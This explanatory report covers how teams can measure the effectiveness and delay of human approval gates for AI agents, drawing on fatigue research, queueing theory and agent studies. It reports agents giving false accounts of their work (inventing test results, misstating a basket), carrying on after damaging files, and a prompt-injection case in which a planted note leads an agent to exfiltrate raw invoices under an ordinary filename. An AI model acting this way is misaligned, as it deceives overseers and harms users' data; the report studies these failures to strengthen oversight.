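A single team will have wider intervals. Suppose approvers at the customer database refuse 80 of 100 planted requests. A version of the formula that works better for small samples gives an interval of about 71% to 87%, so the team still doesn't know whether the gate meets its 80% target. The approvers would need to refuse about 88 of 100 to bring the lower end of the interval up to 80%.

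The approximation fails when approvers make no mistakes, because it gives an interval of zero width. Under the rule of three, the miss rate after n tests without a miss could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. With 60 tests, that is 5%, because approvers who miss 5% of dangerous requests would still catch 60 in a row about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). To support a claim that the gate misses at most 1%, the team would need 300 tests without a miss. A single miss in 60 tests raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

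Scoring individual approvers takes many more tests than scoring the gate. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 projected images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which is enough for a first indication. When a low score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 80%, which took an average of 214 images per screener. If four approvers at the database share 100 planted requests, the team can use the combined results to judge the gate, but each person gets only 25 requests, which is too few to rank the approvers.

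### Reviewing a sample of approved requests

Planted tests show only how well the gate catches dangers that someone thought to plant. To find others, the team can draw approved requests at random and have the owner judge each one again, with more time and information than the original approver had. The team should mix in some refused requests and hide the original decisions, which may sway her. Reviewing the refusals also lets the team estimate the false-block rate.

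The catch rate is hard to measure because misses are rare. In the table of 1,000 requests at the start, the gate stopped 8 dangerous requests and let through 2 among the 970 it approved, so its true catch rate is 80%. Suppose the owner reviews every refusal and a random 200 of the approvals, so that each sampled approval represents 4.85 approvals. She has a 63% chance of drawing neither miss, and would then estimate a catch rate of 100%. If she draws one, which happens about 33% of the time, her estimate is 8 ÷ (8 + 4.85), or 62%. If she draws both, it is 45%. A sample of this size therefore can't produce the true rate.

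The sample has to be far larger at lower base rates. If 1 in 2,000 approved requests is dangerous, the owner must review about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She can find more in the same number of reviews by sampling risky types of request more heavily, such as deletions that affect many records, but she then has to weight the results to match each type's real frequency. She will also miss some dangerous requests herself, which makes the gate look better than it is.

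The sample must be random for its results to describe ordinary use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model re-examine Claude Code sessions from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions. The model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

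These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in all sessions. Auto mode could also look safer than it is if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for minor reasons, because that would lower the share of flagged sessions containing serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result agrees with the experiment on the 1,053 testers but is weaker evidence.

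### Removing the gate at random

A team can measure the gate's overall effect by switching it off for some requests. For low-risk actions that the team can undo, such as edits to draft records with a saved copy, a computer randomly sends each request either to an approver or straight through. Someone who doesn't know which requests skipped the gate then counts the harmful results. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the gate. The comparison includes effects that planted tests miss, such as an agent responding to a refusal by finding a worse way to reach the same goal. It also shows how much delay the gate adds.

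The number of actions this requires is the main obstacle. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ungated actions causes an incident and the gate cuts this to 1 in 2,000. The team wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. With incident rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

actions, where 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, that is about 47,000 actions in each group. An agent that makes 10,000 requests a quarter would need more than two years to supply both groups. To detect a gate that prevents only 13.6% of incidents, the team would need about 790,000 actions per group.

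Planted tests need far fewer requests because every planted request is dangerous. The team needs about 39 at each gate to tell one that catches 80% from one that catches 50%. Ho and colleagues could run their randomised phishing experiment for a similar reason. They expected 10% to 50% of untrained employees to click, so they calculated that about 2,700 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

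Random removal also leaves out the actions that matter most, because no sensible team would let an agent delete live customer records unchecked for an experiment. Approvers may be more careful with those requests than with draft edits, so a gate that does nothing for low-risk actions could still be useful for dangerous ones.

### Counting incidents before and after

Most companies already have incident counts, but comparing the quarter before the gate with the quarter after it can be very misleading, as the phishing study shows. If the health system had sent the vacation email one month and a fake login warning the next, the share of employees who clicked would have dropped from 30.8% to 1.9%, and any training in between would have seemed to prevent 94% of failures. The study avoided this mistake by sending the same emails to an untrained control group. An agent's work also varies from quarter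 to quarter, and a new model can change how often it attempts something dangerous.

Incidents can fall sharply by chance alone. If an agent causes an average of ten incidents a quarter, about one in 15 quarters will have five or fewer, even with a gate that stops nothing. Companies are also likely to add a gate just after an unusually bad quarter, when the count would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the results with those of a similar team that kept working without a gate would help somewhat with both problems, although the two teams may differ in other ways.

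Individual incidents are more useful than the total. If the log shows an approval for a harmful action, the gate missed it. The team can look up what the approver saw, how many requests they had already answered that day and how long they took to decide, then turn the case into a planted test.

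## Why reviewers stop reading what they approve

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people have clicked "approve" so many times that they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both called it a core weakness of human approval in responses to a US government consultation. The term covers several processes that psychologists studied long before AI agents existed, and these processes need different remedies. Sending fewer prompts might help an approver who has grown used to them, but not one who can't tell what a command will do.

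Tiredness within a session explains only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in one, so they let through 83% even when fresh. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, expected no danger, trusted the agent or misunderstood the command.

### Repetition, rarity and long watches

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed computer security warnings on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also heeded fewer permission warnings over time. The decline was much smaller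 in both experiments when the warnings kept changing their appearance, whereas a coding agent's prompts usually look the same every time.

People don't ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. When the browser could not verify a site's encryption certificate, they clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings but 70% of Chrome's. Firefox's warning looked different, and its users saw fewer repeats because Firefox remembered their exceptions by default.

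A follow-up study, *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2014), separated these causes by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. The share who clicked through fell from about 68% to 56%. Appearance therefore accounted for roughly a third of the gap between the browsers, and the rest had other causes, such as repetition and differences between the users.

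Rare dangers are also easier to miss, even for someone who isn't tired of looking. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

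The effect also appears in office work, which is closer than picture search to reading an agent's commands. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. If the same holds for approval gates, reviewers will become less reliable as agents become safer, because dangerous requests will be rarer.

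Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with more complicated images, many misses remained. Giving approvers a few seconds to take back a click might therefore prevent some mistakes, but it won't help someone who never noticed the danger.

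Attention also declines over a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little over the rest of the two-hour session. This task is more like watching an agent's output scroll past than answering prompts, which interrupt the person and require a reply. Anthropic grouped its testers by the number of prompts they had seen, not by time, so the decline among them could reflect either this effect or habituation.

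### Trust in a system that is usually right

People who rely on an automated aid may stop checking the evidence themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that flagged most of the events requiring a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

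Users of AI agents describe the same change in themselves. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person who had at first checked the system's work said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task mattered little. Checking less can be sensible when nearly every request is safe, but it also means that nobody reads the rare unsafe one.

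Telling reviewers about the risks may not be enough to make them read what they approve. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports from one survey, so they don't show that awareness makes anyone careless.

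Hospital prescribing systems have long shown doctors an alert when a drug may interact badly with another, and doctors can usually override it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. But a high override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show that people have stopped reading. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Many of these clinicians had read the alert correctly and found that it didn't matter for their patient.

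*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to test whether alert fatigue came from overload or from growing used to alerts. For reminders about recommended care, each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time, as it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to it. In this setting, crowded visits and useless repeats did more harm than long exposure, and software designers can reduce both the number of reminders and the repetition.

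The way alerts are displayed can affect how often doctors accept them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that checked prescriptions against the same list of drug interactions. One marked each alert by severity, and the other showed them all alike. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second, but the first hospital's system did not let them override those alerts, so the 100% doesn't measure attention. For moderately severe alerts, which doctors at both hospitals could override, the rates were 29% and 10%. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the marking.

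### What agents add

Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production agent systems consist of a raw command on a single line. The approver has to work out the command's effect, whereas a drug alert at least names the danger. Some systems show more, such as a preview of changes to a file, but only for file edits and plans, not for commands.

Even a simple request can produce an approval prompt that is hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a small program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about in-place edits of that kind, so a user tired of reading could have let through every later edit made with the same tool. A short command can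 hide even more, like the clean-and-rebuild command described earlier.

Sometimes the danger lies in a step before the one the reviewer is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even someone who read the prompt carefully would find nothing wrong.

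The approver often has to rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant ordering food with Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. In a later part of the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, which they had relied on instead of checking the result.

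An attacker can exploit reviewers' failure to read what they approve. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Text planted in a web page can influence both what an agent does and how it describes its actions, whereas a browser warning comes from software the attacker doesn't control.

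Approvers may also lack the knowledge to judge a request. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects that passed the automatic checks, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a company should choose approvers for their knowledge of the system rather than their familiarity with the agent.

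### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all of them, and then reviewed its work.

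User review was a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information. At least six reports involved both problems. Failures in the software around the model were a cause in 218 reports and mistakes by the model itself in 168, so user review was rarely the only thing that went wrong.

The researchers attribute the 80 cases to fatigue, since users who left the prompts on would have had to answer hundreds in a session. That is plausible, but the reports can't establish it, because a user may also switch prompts off to save time or out of trust in the agent. No one was reading prompts in those cases, so the 31 cases, where the prompt was at fault, are better evidence about reading. The classification has no category for a clear prompt that a tired person approved anyway, so the study can't show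 how common that is. People are also more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a small one, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, so the figures describe how known accidents happened but can't show how often approval fails.

After an incident or attack, the agent's own account was often no help. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. An approver who judges the next step by the agent's summary of the last one may approve work that builds on damage neither has noticed.

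### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

The explanations so far concern attention and information during the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that using agents may slowly wear away the skills an approver needs, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that judging an agent's work takes knowledge of the task and practice in critical thinking, and that people who delegate the task get less of that practice, so their skills decline and newcomers may never acquire them. Meanwhile, in their account, the agent handles the routine cases and leaves the rare and difficult ones to people who are now less prepared for them.

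*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, dealt with the control of industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People monitor badly, and taking over requires skills that fade without use. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. A company that stops training its approvers once it has a safer agent would be doing the opposite.

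Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, that training could reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which would make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

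Their position paper presents no new data, and the evidence it gathers is uneven. Older research on automation supports the claim that people who are out of practice are slow to take over. The evidence about AI is mostly indirect. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may only mean that they were doing less of the writing. The paper also cites developers' own accounts of feeling distant from code they must review. None of this evidence measures whether an approver catches fewer dangerous actions after months of supervising agents.

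Medicine provides a more direct measurement of lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients were different in the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed too, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the task resembles an approver's because both involve noticing something rare and important.

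Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. That difference makes adapting harder but doesn't rule it out. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice with feedback may explain the improvement, though the researchers did not compare it with practice alone. Whether agent use erodes or builds skill may therefore depend on whether people learn what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues' own remedies include regular work without AI assistance, rotation between tasks and planted errors, none of which relies on approvers noticing their own fatigue.

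### What rarer and clearer prompts should change

If limited attention is the main cause, sending fewer prompts should raise the catch rate, because reviewers have less to get used to, while rewording the prompts should help only for a while. If design is the main cause, prompts that show what a command will do should bring an immediate and lasting improvement, even if the number of prompts stays the same.

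Which prompts are removed matters more than how many. Suppose an approver sees 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If a rule lets 900 safe requests through without a prompt, the share of dangerous requests the approver sees rises from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's experiment, the same rise cut misses from 30% to 16%. But if an automatic check also blocks nine of the ten dangerous requests, the approver sees 91 requests, of which one, or about 1.1%, is dangerous. The approver has about nine-tenths fewer requests to review, which should help with habituation, but dangerous requests are about as rare as before.

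Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant is the closest test of whether fewer prompts help. The people who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the overreach. Another group answered ten prompts, because a model had let eight harmless actions through. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for the first group, yet they approved 46.1% of it. Participants who wrote their own rules answered 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up.

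This is weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts are enough. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up or for a lighter load to relieve it, and a fair test would run for weeks. Some participants probably wanted the extra actions. The rule-writers' figure also excludes actions that their rules had already blocked, and Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment.

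Hossain and colleagues tested clearer prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
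| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%. By the earlier measure, an approval multiplied the odds that a request was safe by about 1.7 with the short description and about 3.6 with the fullest design. People took twice as long to decide and refused somewhat more safe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4.

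Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a redesign of Magentic-UI's display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the original display. Both studies' results make sense if approvers benefit mainly from facts they didn't already have. Rearranging the same facts saves time, but it may reassure people who have overlooked something.

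Wu and colleagues' survey suggests the same. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes to a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This may be because careful people do both, but a diff also gives reviewers something specific to check.

Prompts can become rarer. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that prompts users about access to particular files and holds all changes for a final review. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. But the "user" in that test was a script that always clicked "allow", and the 84% is only a reduction in the number of prompts, so neither figure measures whether people read the prompts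 that remain.

This evidence better supports missing information as the cause of poor decisions on a first reading, and limited attention as the cause of the later decline. The experiment with clearer prompts can't show how long their benefit lasts, because participants knew they were there to judge requests, half the requests were unsafe, and the session took 20 minutes. Even under these conditions, participants with the best design approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably miss a larger share if only one request in a thousand were unsafe.

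The team that runs the customer database could run an experiment at its own gate. It could show half its approvers, chosen at random, how many records each deletion would remove and who last used them, and keep the old prompt for the rest. Planted tests at the usual low rate would give a catch rate for each group. If the new prompt raises the catch rate in the first week and still does in the tenth, the old prompt lacked information that approvers needed. If the difference has disappeared by the tenth week, the team will have to change how many requests each person answers.

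## Measuring the delay a gate adds

Changing what prompts show, or how many requests each person answers, also changes how long the agent waits. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompts that helped people most added about 17 seconds to each decision. That would matter to a programmer who answers hundreds of prompts a day, but it would make almost no difference where a request sits for 20 minutes before anyone notices it. A team has to know which steps take the time before it can shorten the delay or judge how much it matters.

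### Where the time goes

Suppose the agent that maintains the customer database asks at 10:00 to merge 400 pairs of duplicate records. The database's owner is writing a report and opens the request at 10:18. She checks some of the pairs, answers at 10:23, and is concentrating on her report again by 10:33. The agent has other work until 10:05 and is then idle until she answers, because its remaining steps depend on the merge. If she refuses, it might need another 15 minutes to find an acceptable alternative.

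| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an approver | the agent submits the request | the approver opens it |
| Deciding | the approver opens it | the approver answers |
| Return to other work | the approver answers | the approver resumes the earlier task |
| Blocked later steps | the agent runs out of other work | the answer reaches the agent |
| Rework after a refusal | the refusal reaches the agent | the agent finishes another way, or someone drops the task |

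The delay, as defined at the start, is the waiting time plus the deciding time, which here comes to 23 minutes. The agent is idle for 18 of those 23 minutes, so adding all five parts together would count those 18 minutes twice.

An agent can wait a long time for an approval that takes seconds to give. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Eleven switched to another work task while an agent ran, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They found it hard to plan around the wait because, one said, the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The same person often missed the end of a run even while watching for it. People probably miss permission prompts too.

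The time an approver takes to get back into other work is the hardest part of the delay to measure. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. At six requests an hour, a 10-minute recovery from each would use up the whole hour. A programmer who is already watching the agent loses much less time. Approvers can reduce interruptions by answering requests in batches, but if they check the queue once an hour, the average request waits 30 minutes.

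How much time an agent loses at a gate depends on whether it can do other work while it waits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, and found that four wait indefinitely for an answer. This matters most at night. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If it had stopped for permission at 10:05 p.m. with nobody awake to answer, it would have lost nearly the whole night. An automatic refusal after a time limit would have let it continue, but nobody would have made the decision.

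*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the request, tells the agent that approval is pending and lets it work on other tasks. The approver takes as long as before, but the agent is idle for less of that time. The saved copy ensures that the agent carries out the action the approver saw. The customer records may have changed during the wait, so the program should check them again before merging anything.

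Refusals don't always lead to long rework. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the automatic reviewer's refusals, each of which came with a reason. In a test of Caper by Wu and colleagues, a command to update a database's structure would also have deleted three tables. After the refusal, the agent backed up the database and ran only the update script. Rework like this is part of protecting the system, so a team should log it separately from rework after a false block, which only wastes time.

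### Which times to record

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can already export how long each tool call waited for a permission decision, whether the call was approved, and where the decision came from. It separately records how long the action took to run. It also exports a total that includes both, and a team that used this total to measure approval delay would wrongly include the time spent running a slow test suite.

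The exported waiting time doesn't show when the approver first saw the prompt. A 40-minute wait could mean that the approver studied the command the whole time, or that they went to lunch and then clicked "allow" without reading it. A gate that sends requests to a web page can log when the approver opens each one. In a terminal, the approver's first keystroke after the prompt appears is a rough substitute.

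Recording the deciding time separately also helps detect box-ticking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, rejection rates and the quality of sampled reviews among the evidence that a human approver is really exercising control. A person who approves a ten-line script in one second has not read it. A long deciding time doesn't prove that they read it, though, because someone can leave a request open for ten minutes without looking at it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the time spent on each request, approvals per hour and the age of the queue, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer.

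The clock should run through nights and weekends. If an agent submits a request at 6 p.m. on Friday and gets an answer at 9 a.m. on Monday, it has waited 63 hours, but a system that counts only office hours would record almost no delay. The team should also include requests that nobody has answered yet. These are often the slowest, so leaving them out makes the gate look faster than it is.

### Why one average is not enough

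Suppose a gate receives 100 requests. Approvers answer 90 of them in 20 seconds and the other 10, which arrive during meetings, in two hours. The median delay is 20 seconds and the mean is about 12 minutes, but neither matches the two-hour waits that hold up work.

A team should report the median delay because it shows how long a typical request waits, and the mean because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the total delay. It should also report the 95th percentile, the delay that the slowest 5% of requests exceed. This percentile matters most for long tasks. If a task needs 20 approvals one after another, and each has an independent 5% chance of being that slow, the task has a 64% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.95²⁰).

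Two gates can have nearly the same median delay but differ greatly in their longest delays. Wu and colleagues timed an AI approver with and without Caper's report of what a command had done. The median was 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, but the 95th percentile was 6.4 seconds with it and 11.4 seconds without. The tail can also change over time while the median stays steady. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, while the 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes to 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An unnoticed prompt wastes the most time in these long runs.

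Automatic checks based on fixed rules are faster still. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) timed the same rule check at four places in an agent's software and found median times of 40 to 92 milliseconds. A delay that short hardly matters, so a team can concentrate on what the check catches. With a human approver, most of the delay often comes from waiting behind other requests in the queue.

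### How a queue forms

Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, connects the number of pending requests with the time they take:

average number pending = arrivals per hour × average hours from request to answer

Little and Graves explain in *Little's Law* that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, provided the system is stable over the long run. A team can therefore estimate its average delay without timing requests. If the database team checks its queue at random moments and finds an average of five requests, and ten arrive each hour, the average request takes half an hour.

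To predict how the delay will change with the workload, the team needs a model of the reviewer. The simplest has one reviewer, random arrivals and decision times that vary randomly around an average. In this model,

average time from request to answer = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

where the service rate is the number of requests the reviewer could handle per hour if always busy. For a reviewer who can handle 12 an hour, spending 5 minutes on each on average, the model gives these results:

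| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Median | Slowest 5% exceed | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 7 min | 30 min | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min | 21 min | 90 min | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | 42 min | 180 min | 11 |

When arrivals rise from 10 to 11 requests an hour, the average delay doubles, although the reviewer still spends 5 minutes on each request. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. The reviewer can't save idle minutes for when three requests arrive at once, so a reviewer with little spare time clears each backlog very slowly.

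More detailed prompts also add more delay when the reviewer is busy. Suppose the extra detail lengthens the average decision from 5 minutes to 6, so the reviewer can handle only 10 requests an hour instead of 12. At 6 arrivals an hour, the average delay rises from 10 minutes to 15. At 9 arrivals an hour, it rises from 20 minutes to 60. A busy team may have to reduce the number of requests before adding detail to each one.

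If a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue of 11 requests an hour, the average delay falls from 60 minutes to a little over 6, including 5 minutes for the decision itself.

### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are long. It also assumes that the reviewer is always available, the queue can grow without limit, nobody withdraws a request, and a refusal doesn't lead to a new one. The median and 95th percentile in the table are correct only if the reviewer also answers requests in the order they arrive.

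Most gates break several of these assumptions. For instance, the reviewer isn't always available. If 10 requests an hour arrive during a two-hour meeting, the reviewer returns to a backlog of 20. The reviewer handles 12 requests an hour while 10 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes about ten hours.

Refusals send work back into the queue. If one request in ten is revised and resubmitted, a reviewer who receives 10 new requests an hour has to handle about 11.1, and the average delay for each pass rises from 30 minutes to more than an hour.

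Decision times may also vary more than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study people who review AI output. For a single reviewer and random arrivals,

average wait before review = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average decision time

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use and c is the standard deviation of decision times divided by their mean. With exponential decision times, c is 1. At 10 requests an hour the wait is then 25 minutes, and the 5-minute decision brings the total to 30. Now suppose nine requests in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 32. The average decision still takes 5 minutes, but the average wait rises to 53. Sending the rare difficult requests to a separate specialist could therefore shorten the queue for everyone else.

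Some features of real gates shorten the queue. If three agents each stop completely while a request is pending, at most three requests can wait at once. The queue stays short, but the agents sit idle while they wait.

Reviewers can also keep a queue short by looking less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to limit the total time people spend on all tasks responds to congestion by checking only the riskier outputs and spending less time on each, because every minute of review delays the work that is waiting. This result is mathematical and doesn't come from observing reviewers, but it means that a steady delay under a rising workload may be a sign of less careful review. The team should check whether the catch rate has dropped.

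### A company that tripled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines pull request review, a form of approval gate, at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

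| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it silently because it needs no comment, but it's hard to believe that the need for comments fell by nearly half while the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

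The delay also rose for the changes that people did review. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the goal was announced, pull requests labelled as written by AI waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to merge. The researchers excluded reviews by bots, which can respond within seconds and would have made the wait for a first review look close to zero.

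AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision than other changes. The researchers interpret the extra time as a reviewing bottleneck. The AI-written changes may also have been harder to understand for reasons other than their size. Late in the study the company started approving some changes automatically, which probably reduced the measured difference.

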